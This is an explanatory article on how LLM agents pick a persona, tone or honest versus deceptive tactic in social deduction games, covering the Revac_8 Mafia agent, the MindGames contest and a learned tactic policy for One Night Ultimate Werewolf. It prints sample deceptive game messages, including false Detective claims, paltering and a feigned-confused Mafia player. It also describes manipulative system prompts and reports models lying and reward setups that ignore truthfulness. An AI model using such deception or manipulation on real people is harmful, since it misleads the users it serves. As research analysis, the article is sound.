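# How LLM agents choose a persona or tone to persuade and deceive, and how that changes what they do in adversarial settings

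## What persona, tone, persuasion and deception mean here

Large language models (LLMs) are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They can be instructed to write in almost any manner, such as blunt, warm, hesitant or official. Researchers and companies increasingly let these models act on their own in games, price negotiations and conversations with the public, where the manner of a message can determine whether anyone believes it. Some systems choose a manner for each message, while others keep one character throughout. A few also choose whether to tell the truth.

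A system can change how it sounds without changing its decisions (whom it votes against, what price it accepts) or the truth of what it states. Wording, decisions and truthfulness are easy to confuse, partly because the everyday words for them are imprecise.

### Agents and their instructions

An LLM on its own takes in text and returns text. An agent is an LLM that a program runs in a loop, so that it observes a situation, acts or speaks, and observes the result. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, similarly defines an agent in software work as a model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal.

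In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran a text version of the game Among Us in which a copy of Llama 3.2 controlled each player. At each step, the program gave the player its secret role, a description of what it could see, and a list of permitted actions. The player returned a short memory of recent events, written reasoning, and one action. During meetings, players could only speak.

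Those players also had standing instructions that set out their goal and the rules. Developers usually put such instructions in a system prompt, a text that the model reads before the conversation and that the other party normally doesn't see. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, had one model talk to members of the public under two conditions that differed only in the system prompt. One prompt told the model to use particular manipulative techniques to pursue a hidden goal. The other also gave it a hidden goal, but did not tell it to use those techniques and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive.

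Most agents in this field work in an adversarial setting, meaning that at least one other party gains when the agent loses or is misled. A buyer and a seller haggling over a price are in such a setting, as are the two sides in a game of hidden roles.

### Persona, tone and tactic

A persona is a character (traits, identity, manner) given to a model or installed in it and meant to hold across many turns. *Enhancing Consistency of Werewolf AI through Dialogue Summarization and Persona Information* (2026) describes a typical case, in which three hand-written personas, each with sample lines, went into the prompts of a game-playing agent so that it would sound like the same person throughout. A model without any such instruction still has a character. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an LLM learns to simulate many characters during its first training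 on text, and later training brings out and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant. On that account, a chatbot's polite default voice is also a persona.

Tone is the manner of a single message, such as aggressive, withdrawn or warm, whatever its content. A tactic is what the player uses the message to do, honestly or deceptively: give evidence, accuse or defend. A player whose persona is a gruff retired dockworker can send one gentle message without breaking character, and that message can accuse somebody or defend them.

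Developers can set style in three places.

- **The prompt.** Someone writes the persona or the manner into the instructions, as *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) does by putting each character directly into the agent's system prompt.
- **A selector that runs before each message.** A selector is the part of an agent that chooses a tone, emotion or tactic from the current state before the model writes anything. Arya, Anish and Ranjan (2026), in *Revac*, describe one that picks from a menu of tones, among them aggressive and withdrawn, after another part of the agent has analysed the game.
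- **The model's activations or weights.** Activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes a text; weights are the numbers it learned in training and carries from one conversation to the next. Changing the activations while the model runs, without retraining, is called steering. Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, changes the weights, and researchers have used both methods to install manipulative personas.

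The RLHF Book's *Lecture 13*, a teaching text on training language models, ranks prompting, steering and training from least to most effect and effort, and says prompting "gets shockingly far, but not stable". Where a persona or tone is set also affects what an investigator can check afterwards. They can read a prompt and compare a selector's logged choices with the messages that followed, but a change to activations or weights leaves no instruction to read.

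### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion here means changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether honest or dishonest. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses the word more narrowly, for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, explicitly counts deception as persuasion. The wide sense is more practical for experiments because an experimenter who sees an opinion or a price change usually can't tell which part of the conversation changed it. Akbulut and colleagues studied manipulation but named their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because a change of belief might follow from honest persuasion as well as from manipulation.

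*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) treats persuasion as influence that the other person could in principle resist, which separates it from coercion, and divides it into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the person's decision-making. A seller who wins over a buyer with an accurate service record has therefore persuaded the buyer without manipulating them. Manipulation does not require a falsehood, since playing on a person's emotions can get them to act without giving them a false belief.

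Tone is harder to place in this scheme. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reviews attempts to define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery and as pressure, and finds serious problems with each. Guilt trips and nagging are standard examples of manipulation, and neither requires a lie. But dressing up for a job interview also influences people without giving them much of a reason, and it would be odd to call that manipulation. A warm tone seems more like dressing up in some conversations and more like a guilt trip in others. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the line is hard to draw in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise while also shaming a client about their body. So a finding that an agent's warm messages worked better does not show that the agent manipulated anyone.

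### Deception, lies and evasions

Deception is communication meant to produce a belief that the speaker takes to be false, even if the speaker is mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) illustrates this with a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a prisoner sends his interrogators to a cemetery to protect a comrade he believes is elsewhere. The comrade happens to be there, so the prisoner's statement was true, but on the traditional definition he still lied.

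Philosophers often add that an act is deception only if someone ends up with a false belief. Researchers who label game transcripts mostly see messages and cannot directly observe what the listeners came to believe, so they count attempts as deception too.

Falsification is deceiving by stating something the speaker believes is false. Equivocation is deceiving with vague, evasive or ambiguous statements, without an outright lie. Milkowski and Weninger give examples of both from Among Us, a game in which hidden Impostors kill the other players. An Impostor who has just killed someone in the room called Electrical falsifies by claiming to have been in Medbay the whole time. A player equivocates by saying "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened." Milkowski and Weninger add a category of concealment, which is leaving out relevant facts without asserting anything false,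 as when a player reports finishing some tasks but doesn't mention the killing nearby.

A speaker can also mislead with a clear, true statement, which philosophers call paltering. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she went out with him last night.

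How much deception a study finds depends heavily on which of these it counts. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) counts only verifiable false statements, leaving out strategic omissions, masked intentions and misleading truths. That makes the count easier to check, but the Storage line above would not count as deception if the player had been near Storage and had seen nothing. A deception rate from that study would not measure the same thing as one from Milkowski and Weninger.

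In a game, researchers can work out what an LLM "takes to be false" by comparing its statements with the text it receives, which includes its role and the events it has witnessed. An agent contradicts its own information if its input says it is an Impostor and it tells the others it is not. This test is weaker for vague statements. Milkowski and Weninger warn that a model's evasive-looking language may come from training that rewards plausible, safe-sounding text, without any intent to mislead. Confusion about the state of the game can also produce false statements.

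### The rules of Mafia and Werewolf

Mafia, also known as Werewolf, is the best-known social deduction game, a type of game in which players have secret roles and an informed minority hides among an uninformed majority. A moderator, which is a program in the AI versions, assigns the roles. The Mafia (or werewolves) learn who their partners are, while the villagers know only their own role.

Play alternates between night and day. At night the Mafia secretly choose a player to kill. Many versions also give the village special roles that act at night. The Doctor protects one player from being killed, and the Detective (called the seer in Werewolf) learns which side one player is on. During the day the moderator announces who died, and the survivors talk and then vote on whom to remove from the game. The village wins by eliminating all the Mafia. The Mafia win when there are as many of them as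 remaining villagers, because the village can then no longer outvote them.

By day, players rely almost entirely on talk. Anyone may claim to be the Detective, and the others often have no way to check. *An NLP Interface for Social AI Agents in The Resistance* (West and Fendt, 2025) points out that ordinary villagers have no private information, so nobody's opinion is credible just because of who holds it. Players have to persuade each other with arguments from the public record of votes and claims, and with how they come across. Among Us also has a hidden minority and a vote, but adds a map on which the majority, called Crewmates, can also win by completing tasks.

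### One accusation, four ways

In this invented example, nine people play Mafia, and Players 2 and 4 are the Mafia. They killed Player 9 on the first night. The next day Player 3 was the first to accuse Player 5, the group voted Player 5 out, and the moderator revealed that Player 5 was a villager. On the second night the Mafia killed Player 8. Six players remain, and if they vote out another villager today and the Mafia kill one more tonight, the Mafia win.

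Player 4 wants the group to vote out Player 3. In all four messages below, Player 4 knows that Player 3 is innocent.

| Tone | True statement | False statement |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | "Player 3, you started the vote on Player 5, and Player 5 was a villager. Explain that right now." | "I'm the Detective. I checked Player 3 last night: Mafia. Vote now or we lose." |
| Gentle | "Could we look at yesterday again? Player 3 was the first to accuse Player 5, and Player 5 was a villager." | "This isn't easy to say, Player 3. I'm the Detective, and when I checked you last night, the answer was Mafia." |

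Each column has the same claim in different tones, while each row keeps roughly the same tone but changes whether the claim is true. In every case, Player 4 decides to vote against Player 3. A researcher who recorded only that the agent had become more aggressive would not know whether it had started to lie. The false claim carries an added risk in either tone, because the real Detective, if still alive, may contradict it.

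The two true messages are still deceptive, because Player 4 states facts to make the others believe that Player 3 is Mafia, which Player 4 knows to be false. This is called paltering, and a count of false statements would miss it. An honest villager with real suspicions could send either message word for word, so we can't identify the deception without knowing what the speaker knew. Tone isn't a reliable sign of deception either. In the agent that Arya and colleagues built, a Mafia player can use the withdrawn manner after a failed lie, and a villager can use it to watch the debate without becoming a target.

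### Ablations, LLM judges and effect sizes

An ablation is a test that removes or replaces one part of a system to see what that part contributes. To test whether a tone selector helps, researchers would switch it off, keep everything else the same, play many more games against the same opponents and compare the results.

An LLM judge is a language model used to score or label text written by other models. It can label tens of thousands of messages, but its labels need to be checked against people's. Milkowski and Weninger did this with two human coders on a sample of 50 messages.

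The effect size *d* (Cohen's *d*) is the difference between two averages divided by their pooled standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual results spread around the average within the two groups:

*d* = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / pooled standard deviation

If warm sellers get $520 on average, neutral sellers get $500, and the pooled standard deviation is $40, then *d* is 0.5. By a common convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Those labels come from research on people, who vary a lot, but copies of one model can behave almost identically from run to run. If the standard deviation here were $4, the same $20 difference would give a *d* of 5, so it helps to look at the raw difference as well.

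## Revac_8: a Mafia-playing agent that picks a tone each turn

Revac_8 is an LLM agent that plays Mafia and picks a tone before it writes a message. Arya and colleagues, at RV College of Engineering in Bangalore, built it for the MindGames Challenge, a 2025 contest at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Revac_8 came first in the Mafia division that allowed models of any size. Its developers call the tone selector its "arguably most critical innovation", but the win alone doesn't show that the selector contributed most to the agent's success.

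The first of the agent's three main versions, Revac, used one model call to analyse the game and another to act. Revac2_1 added a memory, and Revac_8 added the tone selector. The team did no fine-tuning, so any difference between versions comes from how the program organises its model calls and what it puts into them.

The contest's version of the game, Secret Mafia, has six players: two Mafia, a Doctor, a Detective and two ordinary villagers. Games are short, so an agent may get very few chances to win people over. If the Mafia kill someone on the first night, three villagers (counting the Doctor and Detective) and two Mafia remain. If the players vote out a villager the next day, two are left on each side and the Mafia win. Players call such a moment LyLo, for "lynch or lose".

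### From the game log to a message

The agent first updates its memory, which consists of player profiles and a Social Alignment Graph. The profiles are short texts about what each player has claimed, how they have voted and how consistent they seem. The graph has a point for each player and arrows for what players do to one another. An accusation adds a negative arrow from the accuser to the accused, a defence adds a positive one, and a vote against someone adds a strongly negative one.

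These arrows make some patterns easier to find than in a long chat log. Two players who keep defending each other, especially while one is under suspicion, may be Mafia partners. A player with many negative arrows pointing at them is under pressure from the group, which may be right to suspect them or may be about to vote out a villager.

One case published by the developers shows how the agent used the graph. Players 0 and 3 each claimed to be the Detective and accused the other. Players 4 and 5 then both claimed to be the Doctor. Player 4 said they had protected Player 3, and Player 5 said they had protected themselves. Nobody had died that night, which fitted Player 5's account. The agent found Player 4's support for Player 3 suspiciously convenient and correctly concluded that the two were probably partners.

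The second step is the reviewer, a model call that analyzes the game. The analysis lists deductions and contradictions and estimates how likely each player is to hold each role. The other players never see it.

The Dynamic Tone Selector then uses the review and the current game state to pick a tone. Arya and colleagues describe four tones and give example situations for each, but no fixed formula for choosing between them.

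| Tone | Goal | Situation that calls for it |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Push a suspect into a mistake or a rival role claim | The agent is a villager, and the graph shows a highly suspicious player with few defenders |
| Withdrawn | Draw suspicion away from the agent | The agent is Mafia and a lie has failed, or it is a villager who wants to watch the debate without becoming a target |
| Logically anchoring | Build agreement around established facts | The agent is a villager and can sum up the evidence and propose a vote |
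| Contrarian | Break up a false consensus or test a claim | The graph shows strong group pressure that someone may have manufactured |

Only the first two are purely tones that could go with any content. Logical anchoring also requires the message to present evidence, and the contrarian style requires it to dispute what the group believes, so both are partly tactics. If the selector helps the agent win, the benefit could come from what the messages argue as much as from how they sound. None of the four options specifies whether the agent should be honest.

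Finally, an action step combines the game log, the review and the selected tone into a statement, an accusation or a vote. Because the agent selects its tone before choosing an action, the tone could also affect its vote. Arya and colleagues don't report whether it does. Testing this would require running the same game state with different tones and comparing the votes.

### Two published messages

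In another published case, the game had reached LyLo. Player 1 claimed to be the Detective and said Player 2 was Mafia. Player 2 called this a lie. Player 5 claimed to be the Doctor and to have protected Player 2, and Player 0 was making comments more suited to a moderator. In its review, Revac_8 treated Player 1's report as the strongest lead and favoured voting out Player 2, who was in fact Mafia. It also questioned why Player 5 had protected Player 2, noted that Player 0 seemed to know too much, and sought answers from both before the deciding vote.

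The developers separately give an example of a logically anchoring message that fits this situation, though they don't say it came from the same game. It calls Player 1's check on Player 2 the "one confirmed fact", postpones all other claims and tells the group to vote out Player 2 or lose. It ends with "Any argument against this is a Mafia distraction."

If the message does belong to that game, it calls for the same vote as the review but leaves out the review's doubts. "Confirmed" is also an overstatement, because a Detective's report is only a claim until the moderator reveals a role. A selected tone that calls for authority can therefore lead even an honest villager to misstate the evidence slightly.

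The paper's example of the withdrawn tone, labelled "Withdrawing / Confused", comes from a game in which the agent was Mafia. The agent tells everyone to calm down and says it was only trying to work out what was going on. It adds, "I'm just a normal villager guys, no special powers." Then it agrees that Player 5 looks suspicious and complains that Player 1 has turned on it. We can infer that the group already suspected Player 5, that Player 1 had just accused the agent, and that the agent had no special role to claim in its defence.

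The claim to be a villager is a falsification, but an accused Mafia player would probably have to make it in any tone, so it's hard to attribute the lie to the selector. The selector added the confused tone, which is deceptive in its own right because a player who seems confused appears not to know who the Mafia are. The agent could have given that impression without saying anything false.

Arya and colleagues say that the message imitates a panicked innocent player and diverts attention from the agent's weak position. They describe similar benefits for the other tones. Aggressive messages, they say, often make a player slip up or force them to claim a role. But they don't print the replies or count how often any of this happened, so the examples mostly show that the agent can write in the tone it selected.

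### The contest result

NeurIPS's *The MindGames Challenge* describes the contest as a test of whether agents can model others' beliefs, detect deception and coordinate under uncertainty. Teams could enter an unrestricted division or a small-model division for openly available models with under 9 billion parameters. According to *MINDGAMES* (2026), a report by the organisers and participating teams, 76 teams submitted 944 agents across four games. The organisers froze the entries and reset their ratings for the final stage, in October and November 2025.

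These are the results of four entries in the unrestricted Mafia division:

| Entry | Rating | Games | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revac_8 (1st) | 13.9 ± 3.3 | 52 | 82.7% |
| CerebrAI, version 25 (2nd) | 7.8 ± 3.0 | 50 | 82.0% |
| RLGaming (4th) | 3.2 ± 2.6 | 52 | 75.0% |
| Revac2.1 (7th) | 1.7 ± 2.2 | 85 | 62.4% |

The ratings come from TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed for matching players on Xbox Live. It represents a player's skill as a bell curve with a mean, μ (the current estimate), and a standard deviation, σ (the uncertainty). A surprising result moves the estimate more than an expected one. Leaderboards often show a cautious score, μ − 3σ, which the player's true skill very probably exceeds.

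Revac_8's 13.9 is a mean, since the organisers treat the first number in these tables as the mean (μ) and the second as the standard deviation (σ) when they reuse the ratings to set up opponents for future tests. A cautious score, three standard deviations below the mean, would be 13.9 − 3 × 3.3 = 4.0 for Revac_8 and −1.2 for the runner-up. If we treat the two skill estimates as independent, they imply a probability of about 91% that Revac_8 was the stronger agent. That is decent evidence, though less decisive than the gap between 13.9 and 7.8 might suggest.

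Revac_8 and CerebrAI won almost the same share of their games (43 of 52 and 41 of 50), so the gap in their ratings must come mainly from which players each agent won and lost with and against. Both ratings are also well below 25, the mean at which the organisers say each agent starts, even though both agents won more than 80% of their games. *MINDGAMES* doesn't explain this. TextArena, the platform that ran the games, describes its rating system as a modified version of TrueSkill in *How We Calculate TrueSkill*. It seems safer to compare agents with one another than to read 13.9 as a level of skill.

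A TrueSkill score can't show why an agent wins. Microsoft explains that the classic system updates its estimates only from the teams' final standings in each match. A villager who persuades the whole table gets the same kind of credit as one who says nothing useful and wins because of a teammate.

### The 13-case benchmark

Arya and colleagues also tested all three versions on 13 difficult game situations, with features such as conflicting role claims and nights without a kill. Half of the score is the proportion of players whose roles the agent identifies correctly, and the other half is an LLM judge's rating of its reasoning. The table shows the combined score, with role identification in brackets.

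| Model | Revac | Revac2_1 (adds memory) | Revac_8 (adds tone) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (low) | 0.63 (0.74) | 0.74 (0.78) | 0.72 (0.78) |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.66 (0.62) | 0.66 (0.74) | 0.80 (0.89) |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 0.59 (0.78) | 0.68 (0.82) | 0.65 (0.80) |

The version with memory identified roles better with all three models. After the team added the tone selector, the combined score fell slightly for two models and rose sharply for GPT-5-mini.

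The selector probably didn't cause that rise. The reviewer estimates everyone's role before the selector picks a tone, so the tone can't directly improve the estimates. The rise may be due to some other change between the versions, or to chance. If every case had six players, the benchmark contains 78 roles, and GPT-5-mini's increase from 0.74 to 0.89 amounts to about 12 more correct answers. The falls for the other two models are also too small to suggest that the selector did any harm.

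Tone could indirectly help with identification in a live game. An aggressive message might force a suspect to claim a role, giving the reviewer something new to analyse on the next turn. The benchmark would miss this effect because it uses fixed situations in which nobody replies. Arya and colleagues acknowledge that 13 cases are too few for a statistically robust measure and consider live matches the better demonstration.

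### Surviving other agents' errors

The organisers checked the logs of the live matches and found at least one error in 444 of the 882 Secret Mafia games in the final stage (50.3%). In 399 of these, the main problem was an invalid move. In the other 45, a Doctor tried to protect someone already out of the game.

The game program silently corrected an invalid action by a Doctor or Detective, but an invalid vote got one retry, and a second failure in a row removed the player from the game. Games that broke down lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with 8 to 12 for a normal game. An agent could therefore win by sending valid moves until an opponent failed. The organisers call this an "error-survival confound" and conclude that the Mafia rankings mostly reflect robustness to other agents' failures. As a rule of thumb, they distrust a ranking when more than about 30% of games contain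 errors and the typical breakdown comes before the game reaches half its expected length.

Their detailed breakdown covers only the small-model division, where the problem was extreme. The winner made errors in 4 of its 130 games, while its opponents made errors in 129. The Revac team also entered that division and finished fourth. Its agent made errors in 11 of 122 games and its opponents made errors in 121. An opponent's error ended 58 of those games.

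Those numbers don't apply directly to Revac_8, which faced other opponents, many of them using larger models, but the published totals allow a rough estimate for its division. The seven ranked small-model entries made 798 appearances, or roughly 133 to 160 games at five or six recorded players per game. Even if every one of those games contained an error, about 300 of the roughly 730 games in the unrestricted division would also have contained one. That is around 40%, still above the organisers' threshold.

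We can't tell from this how many of Revac_8's 43 wins depended on an opponent's error. Many errors were harmless, and other careful entries, including CerebrAI's agent, would also have benefited from their opponents' errors. Revac_8's first-place finish does show that it was reliable and competitive among these agents. Arya and colleagues also write of "human-level performance", but the contest can't support that because the agents played only one another.

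### Did the tone selector win games?

Arya and colleagues don't use the most favourable evidence, which is a comparison with their previous version. That version had the memory but no tone selector. In the final stage it won 53 of 85 games, while Revac_8 won 43 of 52. If the two agents were equally good and the games independent, a gap of 20 percentage points would arise by chance only about once in 80 comparisons.

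The two entries had different mixes of opponents and teammates, though, and may have run on different underlying models. The Mafia side won more often than the village throughout the contest, so an agent that drew that role more often would look better. If the unexplained improvement in role identification means Revac_8 was also better at working out who the Mafia were, it would have won more games whatever tone it used.

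CerebrAI's agent won almost the same share of games in this division, about 82%, without Revac_8's menu of tones. That weakens the case that the tone selector was decisive, though it could still have helped Revac_8. CerebrAI's agent instead uses three modes of thinking, one to imagine what players might be planning, one to test those guesses against the evidence and one to look for signs of deception. The team tried about 25 versions, including some built around "Dark Triad" personalities and some that focused on influence.

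RLGaming did measure how each addition affected its agent's win rate, which rose from 52% to 62% with a structured summary of the game, to 70% with explicit beliefs and goals, and to 78% with lessons from its own past games. Most of the improvement came when the agent played for the village, where its win rate rose from 16% to 60%. As Mafia, it won 88% to 96% of the time in every version. If Revac_8's situation was similar, an act such as the confused villager could have raised its Mafia win rate only slightly, and any benefit from the tone selector would have had to come mainly from helping honest players persuade.

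The organisers nevertheless agree with the developers that tone matters. *MINDGAMES* describes tone as "a strategic variable" in Secret Mafia and counts it among the "decisive bottlenecks" in social deduction, noting that most traditional game-playing AI has no comparable problem because its games involve no free conversation. This reasonably describes what the teams found worth building, but it doesn't measure what tone contributed, and it is in tension with the report's own warning about the rankings. The Revac team also contributed to the report. Tone may well matter in a game that players win by talking, but neither paper reports a win rate for Revac_8 with the tone selector switched off, so the claim that tone was decisive is untested.

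### Reluctance to lie as Mafia

Several teams told the organisers that their models tended to avoid lying outright when playing as Mafia. The organisers attribute this to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training that uses people's judgments of a model's answers and tends to favour truthful ones. *MINDGAMES* does not report how often models avoided lying.

Models have lied often in other experiments. In *LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026), a hidden-role game, five players secretly choose whether to cooperate on a mission or sabotage it. All 12 models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were willing to conceal their intentions and lie outright. This doesn't conflict with the contest reports, since a model can lie in some games and still avoid lying often enough to frustrate its developers.

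In the sustainability game in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents announced their next move and then acted. Their actions differed from their announcements 44% of the time when they had no permission to lie and 65% when they did. Most mismatches were bluffs, in which an agent threatened an attack but didn't carry it out, or diversions, in which it attacked someone other than the announced target. Permission had little effect on how often agents promised peace and then attacked. Some mismatches could be changes of plan, so 44% may overstate deliberate deception.

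Reluctance to lie could make tone more important for an agent such as Revac_8. A Mafia player that avoids lying outright can still act confused, say little or agree with an accusation that is already popular. But if Mafia agents adopt a withdrawn tone more often than villagers do, observant opponents could learn to treat it as a sign that a player is Mafia.

### The missing test

The experiment needs three versions of Revac_8 that differ only in how the tone is chosen. One would always use the same tone, another would pick one of the four at random each turn, and the third would use the selector. Each version would play every role equally often against the same opponents. The random version is included because variety alone might make an agent seem more natural. If the selector beats the fixed tone but not the random one, choosing a tone to suit the game has added nothing. A similar comparison,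 for an agent that plays One Night Ultimate Werewolf, a shorter relative of Mafia, replaced the agent's chosen tactics with random ones.

The number of games depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. Suppose that one version wins 50% of its games and another wins 60%. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of games per version is:

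*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

In this formula, 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. Three versions would need 1,155 games, more than the 882 Secret Mafia games in the whole final stage. Correcting for three comparisons would raise the requirement to about 513 games per version. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (2025), which tests models on a simplified game called Mini-Mafia, uses 100 games per combination of models. With that many games per version, researchers would detect a 10-point difference only about 30% of the time.

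A larger effect would be much easier to detect. About 72 games per version would be enough to test the strongest form of the developers' claim, that the selector alone accounts for the whole difference between Revac2.1 and Revac_8.

The organisers have published a set of frozen opponents that would suit this experiment. An agent plays 96 Secret Mafia games against them in rotating seats, and the results list errors separately from wins. Four runs with different random seeds would give 384 games per version. The opponents all come from the small-model division, and one is the Revac team's own entry, so a second set of stronger opponents would be worth adding.

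Researchers could also use these games to see what the tone changes besides the win rate. They could compare the vote the agent casts with the intended vote it recorded before receiving a tone, and check its public statements against its role and what it has seen to find false ones. If the selector made the agent win more while its votes and its rate of false statements stayed the same, that would be good evidence that the way it speaks helps it win.

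## One Night Ultimate Werewolf: training an agent to choose honest or deceptive tactics

An LLM agent can also learn when to deceive. In *Learning to Discuss Strategically*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a small neural network to pick one of six tactics, three honest and three deceptive, each time an agent spoke in One Night Ultimate Werewolf. They also tested the agent with no tactics and with random ones, a comparison still missing for Revac_8's tone selector. They used 2023 versions of GPT-4 and Gemini, which are far weaker than current models, so the win rates are mostly of historical interest.

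### A game in which roles change hands

One Night Ultimate Werewolf has one night, one discussion and one vote. In the five-player version, the moderator shuffles eight role cards (two Werewolves, two Villagers, a Seer, a Robber, a Troublemaker and an Insomniac), deals one to each player and sets three aside. At night, the Werewolves look for each other first. The Seer then looks at another player's card or at two of the cards set aside. The Robber may swap cards with another player and look at the new card, and the Troublemaker may swap two other players' cards without looking. The Insomniac checks its own card last.

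Each player speaks three times and then votes. The player or players with the most votes die, unless nobody gets more than one vote. The village wins if at least one Werewolf dies. A player's side depends on the card they hold at the end of the night, so someone who began as a Werewolf may belong to the village without knowing it.

Players can therefore say false things by accident. Suppose the Seer sees that Player 4 is a Werewolf, and the Robber then takes Player 4's card. If the Seer accuses Player 4 the next day, the accusation is honest but wrong.

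### The six tactics

Jin and colleagues divide messages into evidence, accusation and defence, each of which can be honest or deceptive. An honest message is consistent with what the speaker knows or believes, and a deceptive one is inconsistent with it. Here is how a Robber who has taken Player 4's Werewolf card might use each tactic:

| Tactic | Honest | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | "I was the Robber, and I swapped cards with Player 4." | "I'm the Seer. I checked Player 2, who isn't a Werewolf." |
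| Accusation | "Player 4 started the night as a Werewolf." | "Player 3 is the Werewolf." |
| Defence | "Player 4 isn't a Werewolf any more, so don't vote for them." | "I can't be the Werewolf. I'm still the Robber." |

The false Seer claim closely follows one that the trained agent made in a published game. The other five messages are invented.

The honest accusation in the table counts as honest under Jin and colleagues' definition, but it is paltering because it directs suspicion at a player who no longer has the Werewolf card.

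### What the Robber can gain by talking

Jin and colleagues also analysed a three-player game in which two players start as Werewolves and the third as the Robber. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. They looked for equilibria, in which the players' beliefs fit the evidence and no player could do better by changing only their own strategy.

If nobody talks, the game has an equilibrium in which the Robber always wins. The Robber swaps cards with one of the Werewolves at random and votes for that player, while the two original Werewolves vote for each other. The robbed player gets two votes and dies holding the Robber card. No Werewolf has died, so the original Robber, who is now a Werewolf, wins.

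Talking can change what the other two players believe about the swap. Let α be the probability they give to "the Robber did not switch". In the voting equilibrium that Jin and colleagues derive, the Robber's expected payoff depends only on α:

payoff = 1 + 1/(2α) − 1/(4α²)

At α = 1/3, for example, the payoff is 1 + 1.5 − 2.25 = 0.25. The middle column below gives the probability, (1 − 2α)/(2α), that each original Werewolf votes for the Robber.

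| α | Chance that each Werewolf votes for the Robber | Robber's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1 | −1 |
| 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

The formula holds only for α between 1/4 and 1/2. In that range, a Robber who can move the others from α = 1/3 to α = 1/2 raises its payoff from 0.25 to 1 by talking alone. But the Robber also gets 1 in the silent game, so talking can at best restore that payoff. Jin and colleagues conclude that discussion plays a pivotal role. For the Robber, at least, the result is better evidence that losing control of the other players' beliefs lowers its payoff than that talking is an advantage.

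In the formula, the Robber does best when the other players give a 50% chance to "no switch", whether or not it actually switched. The theorem takes α as given and doesn't model which words would produce it.

The researchers then had LLM agents play this three-player game and measured their distance from equilibrium with NashConv, the total players could gain if each switched to their best reply to the others. Allowing discussion moved the agents further from equilibrium. Adding a policy for choosing tactics brought them closer, and a trained policy did this better than asking the LLM to choose. A low NashConv score doesn't necessarily mean that the agents were persuasive, because Gemini scored closer to equilibrium than GPT-4 partly because its two Werewolves often both voted for the Robber, who then had no better reply.

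### How the policy learns

Training took about two and a half hours on a consumer graphics card, using games that GPT-4 had already played.

1. **Game logs.** GPT-4 played 120 five-player games, three for each of 40 deals of the cards. With five players speaking three times each, this gave 1,800 turns, and the researchers recorded which of the six tactics GPT-4 chose on each.
2. **State.** For every turn, they took the discussion so far and the player's beliefs about everyone's role. An OpenAI embedding model turned this text into a list of 1,536 numbers, which represents its meaning in a form that a small network can use.
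3. **Action and reward.** The action was the tactic, and the reward came from the result of the game.
4. **Learning.** A method called Conservative Q-Learning trained the network to estimate the value of each tactic in each state.
5. **Play.** In a new game, the LLM writes down its beliefs and the network picks a tactic. The LLM then receives that tactic as an instruction and writes a speech of under 50 words.

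The researchers trained on old logs because playing new games with an LLM was too slow. This creates a problem: the network may overestimate a tactic that rarely appears in the logs, and no new game will correct it. Conservative Q-Learning deals with this by minimising a loss with two parts:

loss = 4 × average of [log Σ exp *Q*(*s*, *z*) − *Q*(*s*, *z*₀)] + ½ × average of [*Q*(*s*, *z*₀) − target]²

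Here *Q*(*s*, *z*) is the estimated value of tactic *z* in state *s*, *z*₀ is the tactic GPT-4 used, and the sum runs over all six tactics. The first part penalises high values for tactics other than GPT-4's choice. The second fits the estimate to the reward for this turn plus the slightly discounted estimated value of the next turn. The trained policy therefore tends to choose the tactics GPT-4 would, unless the results favour a different one.

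According to the paper's main text, a player receives a reward only after its last turn, but according to the appendix, every turn receives 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Neither version rewards true statements more than lies, so the policy will choose honest tactics only if they seem to help it win or if GPT-4 used them often. The published prompt for the Robber also tells the LLM that deception is encouraged during the discussion.

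The agent votes based on its beliefs and the discussion, without instruction from the tactic policy. The chosen tactic can still affect its vote indirectly, because the agent's speech and the replies to it become part of the discussion.

### Did choosing tactics win games?

In the main five-player test, the tested agent always ran on Gemini and sat in the third seat. Its teammates and opponents in the other four seats were all copies of an agent that tracked beliefs but had no tactic policy. Each figure below is a win rate over 30 games.

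| Tested agent | Other players on Gemini | Other players on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither beliefs nor tactics | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Beliefs, no tactic policy | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Beliefs, random tactics | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Beliefs, tactics chosen by the LLM | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Beliefs, tactics chosen by the trained policy | 0.70 | 0.50 |

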